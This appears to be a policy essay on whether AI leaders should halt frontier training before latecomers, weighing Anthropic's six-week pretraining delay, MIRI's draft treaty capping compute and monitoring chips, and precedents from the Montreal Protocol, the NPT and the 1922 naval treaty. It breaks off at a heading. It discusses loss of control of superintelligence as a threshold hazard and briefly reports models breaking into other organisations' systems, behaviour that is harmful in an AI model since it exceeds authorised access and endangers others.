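OpenAI's responses to faults in its own systems do not show that it would go first for the sake of others. A developer with no interest in fairness towards latecomers might have done the same to avoid lawsuits or another attack. Similarly, an oil company that shuts a platform after a blowout normally plans to resume production after repairs, so it has not begun a phase-out.

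OpenAI's leaders have long preferred a limit that everyone accepts. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might collectively agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. In November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

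The concern is reasonable, because OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. But promising to stop when others do doesn't commit a company to stopping first.

### Anthropic's policy and its six-week delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models, once contained a pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the February 2026 version, which says the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

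One argument for such a condition is that a lead is a kind of capacity, because a developer that has one can stop for a while and keep its place. But Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. The condition also limits any pause to roughly the length of the lead, which may be much shorter than the safety work requires.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The first step of his plan was to place independent evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. The later steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments, would require others to act. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace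 the frontier" and supported access for evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting, and argued that a coordinated slowdown could preserve developers' commercial advantage and the United States' lead. An early phase-out date for Canada, by contrast, is meant to leave more of the carbon budget to poorer producers. Amodei's plan would leave latecomers nothing comparable, although they would benefit from any reduction in the danger.

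Anthropic has also slowed down without waiting for its rivals. By late October it had decided to delay training its next model. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) had not improved enough by then. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described this as a first step towards following rules that he wanted governments to impose on everyone. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

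Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller-scale internal research continued. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it to make future models more capable. This experimental waiting period was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require.

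*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of that lead.

The effect on the danger may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company can keep developing better methods during the delay and apply them when training starts. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research. In Lifland's model, it would then postpone full automation of AI research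 by about two weeks. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, but they show how a delay can hurt a company while barely slowing the technology.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, questions whether there was much sacrifice. Outsiders never saw the original start date, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, filed on 26 October. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

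The prospectus makes it more likely that the delay was real, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, so outside checks may also improve.

Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier decision. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse, but the developer can still use the model to build the next one.

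Anthropic's six-week delay comes closer to going first than OpenAI's September pause, because Anthropic made a sacrifice before an accident forced it to. But the delay still falls well short of a halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Canada could make a similar argument for remaining a large oil producer while it improved the industry's standards, but few supporters of a phase-out would accept that as going first.

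Lifland, by contrast, argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer to negotiate is serious. If, after hard negotiation, China still seemed determined to race, he would resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing. His proposal is closer to what climate negotiators mean by taking the lead, although the pause would be a trial offer rather than a permanent concession.

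### Would the US government make its companies stop first?

The US government has not asked today's AI leaders to stop first. Chatham House argues that the government has no incentive to bind its AI industry through international agreements, because the US hosts many of the largest companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses. It says the administration prefers to protect the industry from regulation, and that President Donald Trump has tried to stop individual states from regulating AI.

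Some of this has changed since the summer's security failures. In September, the White House reached an accord with leading developers that encourages outside scrutiny, and announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the accord is voluntary, and both measures resemble safety rules for oil rigs more than an end date for oil, because neither requires a company to delay training.

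The kind of law Amodei proposes would go further. It would apply to companies at or near the frontier, could block the training or release of models that lacked adequate safeguards, and would impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If Congress passed it without a matching agreement from China, the United States would in effect be slowing down first.

The country might be able to do this and keep its lead, at least for a time. Lifland estimates that such a waiting period would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On these figures, the rule would use up roughly 30% to 80% of the lead if Chinese developers did not slow down as well. A much longer halt would use up all of it, which is why Lifland thinks international agreement is probably necessary.

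Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. States have led American regulation so far, and Amodei wants any federal law to let them go further in most areas.

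## Can later AI developers be given more time?

Calverley and Anderson's schedule gives Chad until 2050 because Canada and other rich producers would stop in 2034, leaving Chad a larger share of the carbon budget. An equivalent rule for AI would require the United States to halt first and let France or India continue for some years. That makes sense only if an American halt makes room for other countries' development.

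### Sums and weakest links

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that for some public goods only the total contribution matters, while for others, which he called weakest-link goods, the smallest contribution determines the result. His example was a low-lying round island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours build their walls.

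Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, later applied this distinction to global problems. He treated limiting climate change as a matter of total effort and eradicating smallpox as a weakest-link problem. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and until then the disease could spread to other countries.

The difference between a cumulative hazard and a threshold hazard can be written in two lines:

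- Warming depends on q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ, where each q is one producer's emissions.
- Loss of control occurs if max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) ≥ T, where each c is the capability of one developer's most advanced system and T is the level at which people can no longer control it.

Canada can cut its fossil fuel production to make room for Chad's, but an American AI developer that stops does nothing to keep an Indian or French developer below the limit on frontier AI.

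Climate change has thresholds too, such as the warming at which an ice sheet would collapse. But the world would reach that point through everyone's combined emissions, whereas one AI developer might cross a threshold alone, even if that threshold is not sharply defined.

Smallpox also suggests that fairness might involve financial help when extra time is dangerous. Rich countries helped pay for vaccination in poor ones, partly because they could not otherwise be rid of the disease themselves. The leaders in AI would have a similar selfish reason to pay latecomers to hold back. But countries that were slow to eliminate smallpox could still do so later, whereas Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft, argue that the world could not recover from even one uncontrolled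 superintelligence.

### Nobody knows where the line is

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about an early version of the draft, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so Scher recommends braking now.

This argument supports stopping the leader more strongly than stopping a follower, because the follower is repeating what the leader has already done. If the leader has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and kept control of it, a follower that trains a similar model by similar methods is unlikely to be the first to lose control. A follower could therefore have some extra time at little added risk, provided it stopped before it overtook the leader.

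There are three reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Methods improve, so a model trained later with the same amount of computing may be more capable. If a follower has poor security, thieves might copy its model even though the leader had guarded a comparable one well. Each developer that catches up also adds to the number that could quickly go further if they broke the agreement.

Uncertainty about where the line is may also make an agreement harder to keep. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in laboratory games in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Groups usually succeeded when they knew how much they needed, but cooperation collapsed when the amount was uncertain. A compute cap would give governments a known line, but a government that thought the real danger lay far above the cap might still be tempted to exceed the cap.

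### Harms that add up

Many of the harms people expect from AI, such as fraud, job losses and surveillance, are likely to grow with its total use and do not depend on one developer crossing a threshold. For these harms, lighter use in the United States could offset heavier use in India, so a later date for India would make as much sense as it does for oil. But a halt in training would be a poor remedy, since people could still use existing models to commit fraud or replace workers. Scher and colleagues think a halt would still help by giving governments time to prepare for more capable systems.

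Others accept that a developer might lose control of a system but doubt that there is a sharp threshold. On this view, each year of frontier development might carry some chance of disaster, which would rise gradually as systems became more capable. Small chances roughly add up, so a leader that stopped early would reduce the total risk and could allow a follower more time.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leader working at 5 × 10^26 FLOP creates a 1% chance of disaster each year and that risk is proportional to training compute. A follower at a tenth of that scale then creates a 0.1% chance each year. If the leader stopped a year early, that would offset ten years of work by a follower that stayed at its present scale. But a follower that increased its training compute fivefold every year would use up the same 1% in about 21 months. So even if AI risk is cumulative, the leader's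 early stop gives a follower little extra time unless the follower accepts a ceiling on its training compute.

The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) fits this gradual view better than a ban does. Development above a compute threshold would require rigorous scrutiny, including audits of models, information security and company governance overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes. No country would need a stopping date, since a latecomer could pass the threshold whenever it satisfied the auditors. But the leaders could do the same, and they have more experts to help them through an audit, so they might well stay ahead.

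### How soon would a follower catch up?

Suppose the leader stops at 5 × 10^26 FLOP while a follower at 5 × 10^25 may continue, and the follower increases its training compute fivefold each year. (Scher and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training grew four- to fivefold a year.) After t years the follower is training with:

5 × 10^25 × 5^t FLOP

A follower that starts with a tenth of the computing used for the leader's last model, and increases it fivefold each year, catches up in about 17 months (5^t = 10 when t ≈ 1.43 years). After three years it is using 12.5 times as much as the leader's last model. An oil producer with a later phase-out date uses up its share of the carbon budget at a declining rate, whereas this follower would do most of its growing at the end.

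Better methods would shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long the follower would take to match the leader's last model under different rules, if it could keep up these rates.

| What the follower may do | Time to match the leader's last model |
|---|---|
| Increase compute fivefold a year, with no better methods | 17 months |
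| Increase compute fivefold and improve methods threefold a year | 10 months |
| Stay at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and improve methods threefold a year | 25 months |
| Stay at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with no better methods | Never |

A ceiling on compute would therefore delay the follower by little more than a year if research continued. To prevent the follower from overtaking the leader, an agreement would also have to limit research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

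Open models, which anyone can download, could shorten the extra time further. If the best open model were four months behind the frontier, a follower could continue training it instead of starting from its own weaker model, and might catch up in about four months. Only a country with a great many chips could work at that pace. Open models would also soften the effect of a halt on countries that had built nothing. Those countries could keep using a model only four months behind the best, but they would not have learned to make one.

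Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and no one restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Any later date for France or India would have to fall within that period, unless it came with a ceiling on their AI development. A gap of sixteen years, like the one between Canada's and Chad's dates for phasing out fossil fuels, would be too long.

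### Four ways to limit the same two developers

An agreement could freeze each developer at its current level, set one cap for both, or stop the leader and let the follower continue up to a ceiling. A common cap could be above or below the follower's level. The table applies these limits to the example's leader and follower, assuming for now that methods do not improve. A follower growing fivefold a year would take one year to reach 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the leader's level.

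| Limit | New training allowed | Who is ahead afterwards | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each frozen at its present level | Leader 5 × 10^26, follower 5 × 10^25 | Leader, by a factor of ten | Models, chips, data, income and the right to train larger models |
| One cap above the follower | Both 2.5 × 10^26 | Equal in new training after a year, but the leader's old model is twice as large | Models, chips and data, with income under growing competition |
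| One cap below both | Both 10^24 | Leader, through its existing models | Models, chips, data and most of its income |
| Leader stops first, follower has a ceiling | Leader none, follower 2.5 × 10^26 | Leader, by a factor of two after a year | Models, chips and data, but its income falls as the follower improves |

Freezing each developer at its present level is grandfathering. The tenfold lead in compute would last as long as the agreement, and the advantage might grow, since the leader could apply each new method at ten times the follower's scale. A developer with no large model would have no allowance.

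A common compute cap set above the follower's current level erodes the lead by letting the follower catch up in scale, but it might not stop the frontier from advancing. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then within about eight months the leader could train a new model at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP that outperformed its old one.

A common cap set below both developers' current capabilities preserves the lead in existing models. It is the safest of the four options if the line is near, and probably the one that suits the leading company best commercially.

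Stopping the leader first comes closest to what Muttitt and Kartha propose for oil. It narrows the lead without allowing anyone to use more compute than the leader already has. But the follower would need strict limits on research as well as on compute, because if its methods became twice as efficient, its models at the compute ceiling would match the leader's. The follower could also break the agreement. At its earlier rate of growth, it could go from the ceiling to the leader's level in about five months, so inspectors would need to notice and other governments would need to respond within that time.

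Chips also affect who leads if the limit ends. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about two months. A country with 1,000 of these chips would need almost sixteen years. All four limits leave the leader's chips in place, so the leader could resume large training runs long before a country with few chips. But AI chips are usually useful for only a few years, so after a long halt the advantage would go to whoever had been able to buy replacements.

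### MIRI's draft: one cap below everyone

MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop new frontier training everywhere. It is a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues think models trained at the ceiling with 2025 methods are safe, but they want a margin for better methods. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also cites the strong capabilities of current models.

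The margin would not last if research continued. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP today after about five years and eight months. A single breakthrough could shorten that. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

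The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. This is hard on latecomers, because a country with few chips might otherwise hope to catch up through such research. The draft would largely prevent that, as well as catching up through larger training runs.

#### Existing models

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many were open models, which they consider impossible to recall. Their draft instead limits how far anyone can modify these models.

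Scher and colleagues cite two arms treaties as precedents for a cap below the current maximum. The 1922 naval treaty required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, and under the 1991 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union phased out thousands of nuclear warheads. MIRI's draft requires no similar reduction in existing AI models, so it resembles a naval treaty that forbids new battleships but lets each navy keep its fleet.

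Scher and colleagues nevertheless list giving up the American lead among the draft's drawbacks. The United States would be unable to extend its lead, but it could keep its existing lead for years.

The leaders might keep less of their lead than this suggests. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model is already dangerous to run, governments must control its use as well as further training. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Since then, models from several American companies have broken into other organisations' systems. If governments also restricted the use of the most capable models, that would weaken latecomers' complaint about a frozen lead, but it would also give the leaders less reason to sign.

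#### Chips and the order of registration

Every party would have to find its clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, and move them into monitored facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running older models, but would have to switch them off if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing.

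The deadline is the same for rich and poor countries. However, an appendix suggests registering clusters in order of size:

- 10,000 H100s or more on the first day
- 1,000 by day 10
- 100 by day 100
- 16 in the second year

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so American companies would have the most to register at the start. A country with only a few small clusters would in effect get more time.

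This is a form of sequencing based on danger and ease of detection. A cluster of 100,000 chips can reach the ceiling in hours, whereas one of 16 chips would need two years. A small cluster in a rich country would get the same extra time as one in a poor country. The order applies only to registration, so it would not give anyone more time to train above the ceiling.

#### Does any party get longer?

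Scher and colleagues propose no later date for poorer or less advanced countries to comply with the training limits. Members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. MIRI also wants wealthier parties to help cover lower-income parties' costs and give them technical help and access to computing power for approved uses. Offering a poor country financial help but no extra time is close to what Muttitt and Kartha recommend for a country such as Mozambique before its gas industry developed.

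Latecomers would also have less say than the leaders. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French company could train a model at a tenth of the ceiling only if the governments of its two largest foreign competitors agreed.

An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was more generous. Published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it included a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each had a seat, and the other ten seats went to elected countries, spread equitably across regions. Most decisions needed only a majority, so the elected members could have outvoted the United States and China together. A developer could also proceed with a medium-sized run if the agency did not respond within 30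 days.

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it reflects where power over AI lies and because fewer members can change the rules faster. The council could add members later. But both leaders would have to consent to any loosening of the limits, including one that let a latecomer catch up.

The rules on chips would also make it harder for a country to join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. Parties could generally buy AI chips from one another, but they would need the agreement of the whole council to buy the machines that make them. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world produced each year. These rules would keep a country such as India dependent on foreign chips even if it did not intend to withdraw.

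### Could a country get more time by staying out?

A government that disliked these terms might refuse to sign. The draft cannot impose treaty duties on such a country, but it would make independent development very difficult. Parties would normally refuse to sell the country AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation to sell it many other advanced chips. The country could still rent AI computing power in member states under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could withdraw this access too.

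MIRI adds import bans on AI services from countries outside the agreement. If there were credible evidence that such a country was trying to build superintelligence, parties could escalate from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI facilities. The same measures could apply to a party that broke the rules.

MIRI thinks these controls could work without every country joining, because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and a handful of companies supply the memory. Existing chips in countries outside the agreement would also wear out or become obsolete. MIRI's view is plausible if the United States, China and their close allies all take part. If China stayed out, it would keep its own growing chip industry, and the controls would be much weaker.

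A country could not gain time by leaving the agreement either. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. China or the United States could ignore that duty more easily than India could.

Imposing a rule on countries that never agreed to it, by force if necessary, needs a strong justification. MIRI's justification depends on superintelligence being a threshold hazard. If the main harms of AI are cumulative, or the dangerous level is far above what a latecomer could soon reach, bombing a data centre in a country trying to catch up would be very hard to defend.

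### Extra time at the end of a halt

Latecomers could also be treated differently when a halt ends. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear what conditions should determine when governments relax such limits. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a years-long record of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse. These conditions address when development would be safe enough to resume, but not who would resume first.

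If all developers restarted on the same day, those that owned the most chips would move ahead almost immediately. Governments could instead let the developers that were behind restart first, but only advance to the level the leaders had reached before the halt. This would resemble stopping the leader first and capping the follower, but the catching up would happen after years of safety research, when it should be less dangerous.

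The leaders would have to agree in advance to give up part of their advantage, and latecomers would have to trust them to do so years later. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility that development would instead resume in a single project under global monitoring. If countries shared control of that project and its results, it would matter much less who had been ahead when the halt began.

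## How did latecomers respond to earlier treaties that treated them differently?

Earlier treaties on other dangerous products also set different terms for different countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to cut back on ozone-destroying chemicals first and gave poorer ones ten more years. China and India joined only after its terms improved. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five leading countries keep their nuclear weapons but barred latecomers from acquiring them, and India never signed it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the relative sizes of the great navies. Japan signed it but gave notice twelve years later that it would leave.

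### Montreal Protocol: the leaders stop first

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, break down the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to freeze CFC production and then halve it. The original clause on developing countries, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 5*, let those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per head delay each step by ten years, but they had to stay below that level in the meantime.

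China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol. In *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Pfluger (2010) traces their refusal largely to cost and fairness. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs, roughly twenty times as much per person as the rest of the world. China and India wanted developed countries to pay the full extra cost of switching to other chemicals. India also feared that its firms would come to depend on substitutes that only foreign companies could make, which critics called "green imperialism".

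The latecomers' absence threatened to undo the Montreal Protocol. Pfluger cites a projection that growing demand in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four followed the rules. The treaty allowed this because its limit on their use was set per person. China, with 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of world production in the early 1970s.

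#### The London offer

Rich countries made a better offer in London in June 1990. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets out the new terms:

- Rich countries would end CFC production and use by 2000, instead of only halving them.
- A Multilateral Fund would pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching. It would have $160 million for three years, and up to $80 million more if other countries joined.
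- Members would take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes and the related technology to developing countries on fair terms.
- Developing countries would hold half the seats on the committee running the fund, and a disputed decision would need a majority of both groups.

In the new text, the parties also accepted that developing countries' ability to meet their limits would depend on this help. A country that fell short because the money or technology was inadequate could report the problem, and the others could not start proceedings against it until they had met to discuss the report. Poor oil exporters have no such protection if they promise to stop extracting before any money arrives.

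Staying out of the Montreal Protocol also limited a country's trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993, with restrictions on products containing CFCs to follow. Chinese refrigerator makers earned a lot from exports, so they stood to lose customers if China stayed out.

India's representative said in London that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, but that the new one met many of their concerns. China's representative promised to recommend ratification. A year later China announced that it would join, and members raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined in 1992. Pfluger concludes that money, technology and the threat of sanctions persuaded both governments, although India remained more reluctant. Two-thirds of India's CFC users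 were small or informal businesses that officials did not know how to find or convert.

#### What happened during the delay

Production in both countries grew during the delay. India had four CFC factories in 1989 and was the world's second-largest producer ten years later, according to India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*. Its rank rose partly because rich countries had almost stopped producing CFCs. But the rules also gave developing countries a reason to expand. From July 1999 they had to freeze output at their average for 1995 to 1997, so a country that produced more in those years could produce more afterwards.

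The treaty survived this growth. Rich countries moved their deadline for CFCs forward to 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. The world has now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

Down To Earth's *The road ahead* describes the fund as pivotal in getting developing countries to ratify. China received the most money and India came second, though India complained about its share. The fund was also cheap, paying out $876 million by 1999, or roughly $100 million a year. The support that the Civil Society Equity Review thinks poorer fossil fuel producers need would cost more than a thousand times as much.

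#### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in October 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs too, and this time they split developing countries into two groups.

| Group | First limit on HFCs | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut by 2036 |
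| China, Brazil and most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut by 2047 |

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have later dates for phasing down HFCs than Chad, which is far poorer. Negotiators were worried about very hot countries, where the alternatives to HFCs were less proven. The order depended partly on which countries could use a substitute, which a ranking by income would not have reflected.

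By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The 22 that had not included Iran, Iraq and Qatar, so even the latest deadlines did not persuade every country to ratify. Money has also become harder to raise. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported during the talks. Governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new. The previous three-year total was $965 million.

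#### How far CFCs resemble AI

A few rich countries made most of the world's CFCs, much as a few companies in two countries now train most frontier AI. India feared depending on foreign chemical firms, and a country that has only a licence to use an American model is similarly dependent on a foreign company.

The chemical industry, however, could offer a substitute that did the same job. Pfluger notes that people did not care what cooled their refrigerators as long as it worked. By contrast, a narrow AI system for medical diagnosis would not replace everything that a more capable general system might do. Sharing the technology was also fairly safe, because knowing how to make a substitute did not help a country make something worse, whereas teaching a country to train advanced AI might help it do so.

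Ozone damage is cumulative, like warming, so a later date for India was workable. Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the air, a method that cannot detect AI training runs. They have found that governments' reports on one gas, HFC-23, do not match what atmospheric readings imply.

### Non-Proliferation Treaty: the latecomers stop

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material.

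In return, latecomers received two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to share it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no date.

The NPT took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Many of them had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little. For others, the main benefit was that their neighbours would go without one too. West Germany and Japan could probably have built nuclear weapons but were under American protection. South Africa did build some, and joined the treaty in 1991. Its foreign minister calls it the only country to have developed such weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them, according to Africanews'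 *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

#### India's refusal and North Korea's exit

China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accepted China as a nuclear power but would have barred India from having nuclear weapons. India's government refused to join, calling this discrimination and arguing that the existing nuclear powers should also take on binding duties. India tested a device in 1974 and several more in 1998. Pakistan and Israel did not join the treaty either.

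India's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it harder to import nuclear technology, because supplier countries tightened their export controls after its 1974 test. In 2008, however, they agreed to exempt India, so it could buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and remaining outside the treaty. A latecomer with a large economy and powerful friends may be able to wait for better terms, but most countries could not count on that.

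North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when it was already building up its nuclear programme. After a dispute over inspections, it announced in 1993 that it would leave, then suspended the decision. The United States promised it fuel oil and help obtaining two power reactors, but that deal collapsed. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT requires only three months' notice to leave. Unlike MIRI's draft AI agreement, it does not make a departing country give up the facilities it built as a member.

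#### The unfinished promise of disarmament

The leaders have partly disarmed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has just over 12,000 today. But UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the total is expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

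Countries without nuclear weapons lost some of their leverage in 1995, when the NPT's members made it permanent, because they could no longer threaten to let it lapse. Many of them turned to a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its parties, adopted in July 2017 and in force since January 2021. It has 75 parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it binds only countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these dissatisfied countries have also stayed in the NPT.

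The NPT's members meet every five years to review progress. Their 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. Its president called this "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). During the negotiations, the draft text lost a statement that making the treaty permanent did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons permanently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

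Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), however, names the conflict over Iran as the primary cause of the failure, so it would be wrong to blame mainly the latecomers' resentment. Members could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breaches of its obligations, and Russia, China and Iran then blocked a smaller decision on procedure. The previous conference failed because Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

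Iran's case also raises doubts about how much treaty membership protects a country. Iran's representative complained that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Britain's representative replied, in effect, that Iran had failed to cooperate fully with inspectors for more than twenty years.

#### Where AI is closer to nuclear weapons

Like nuclear technology, AI has military and civilian uses that are hard to separate. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a data centre that runs permitted models may be able to train forbidden ones. A promise to share the technology is therefore hard to reconcile with a promise to stop it from spreading, a conflict the Montreal Protocol largely avoided.

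A halt in AI could be less one-sided than the NPT, because MIRI's draft would stop the leaders from training larger models, while the NPT does not stop the five recognized nuclear states from designing new warheads. But it could be harder on latecomers in another way. A country can prosper without nuclear weapons and earns no export income from having them, whereas an AI leader could go on selling its existing models around the world.

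### Washington Naval Treaty: a fixed ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could easily afford. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many of their ships and limit the rest. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy were allowed 175,000 each. This was a form of grandfathering, because it roughly preserved the existing order of the navies.

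Japan's negotiators had asked for 70% of the American total but got 60%. The gap was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. This small gap mattered because Japanese naval planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be 1.5 times the size of the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70%, just below that level, but 1.67 times at 60%.

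Japan received a security concession rather than money. The United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their territories in the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which would have made it hard for either fleet to fight near Japan. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, also thought Japan would lose an unlimited naval race. The navy already took about a third of government spending, and the United States had a much larger economy. The treaty gave Japan an inferior ratio, but Japan expected a worse one without it.

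#### Why Japan left

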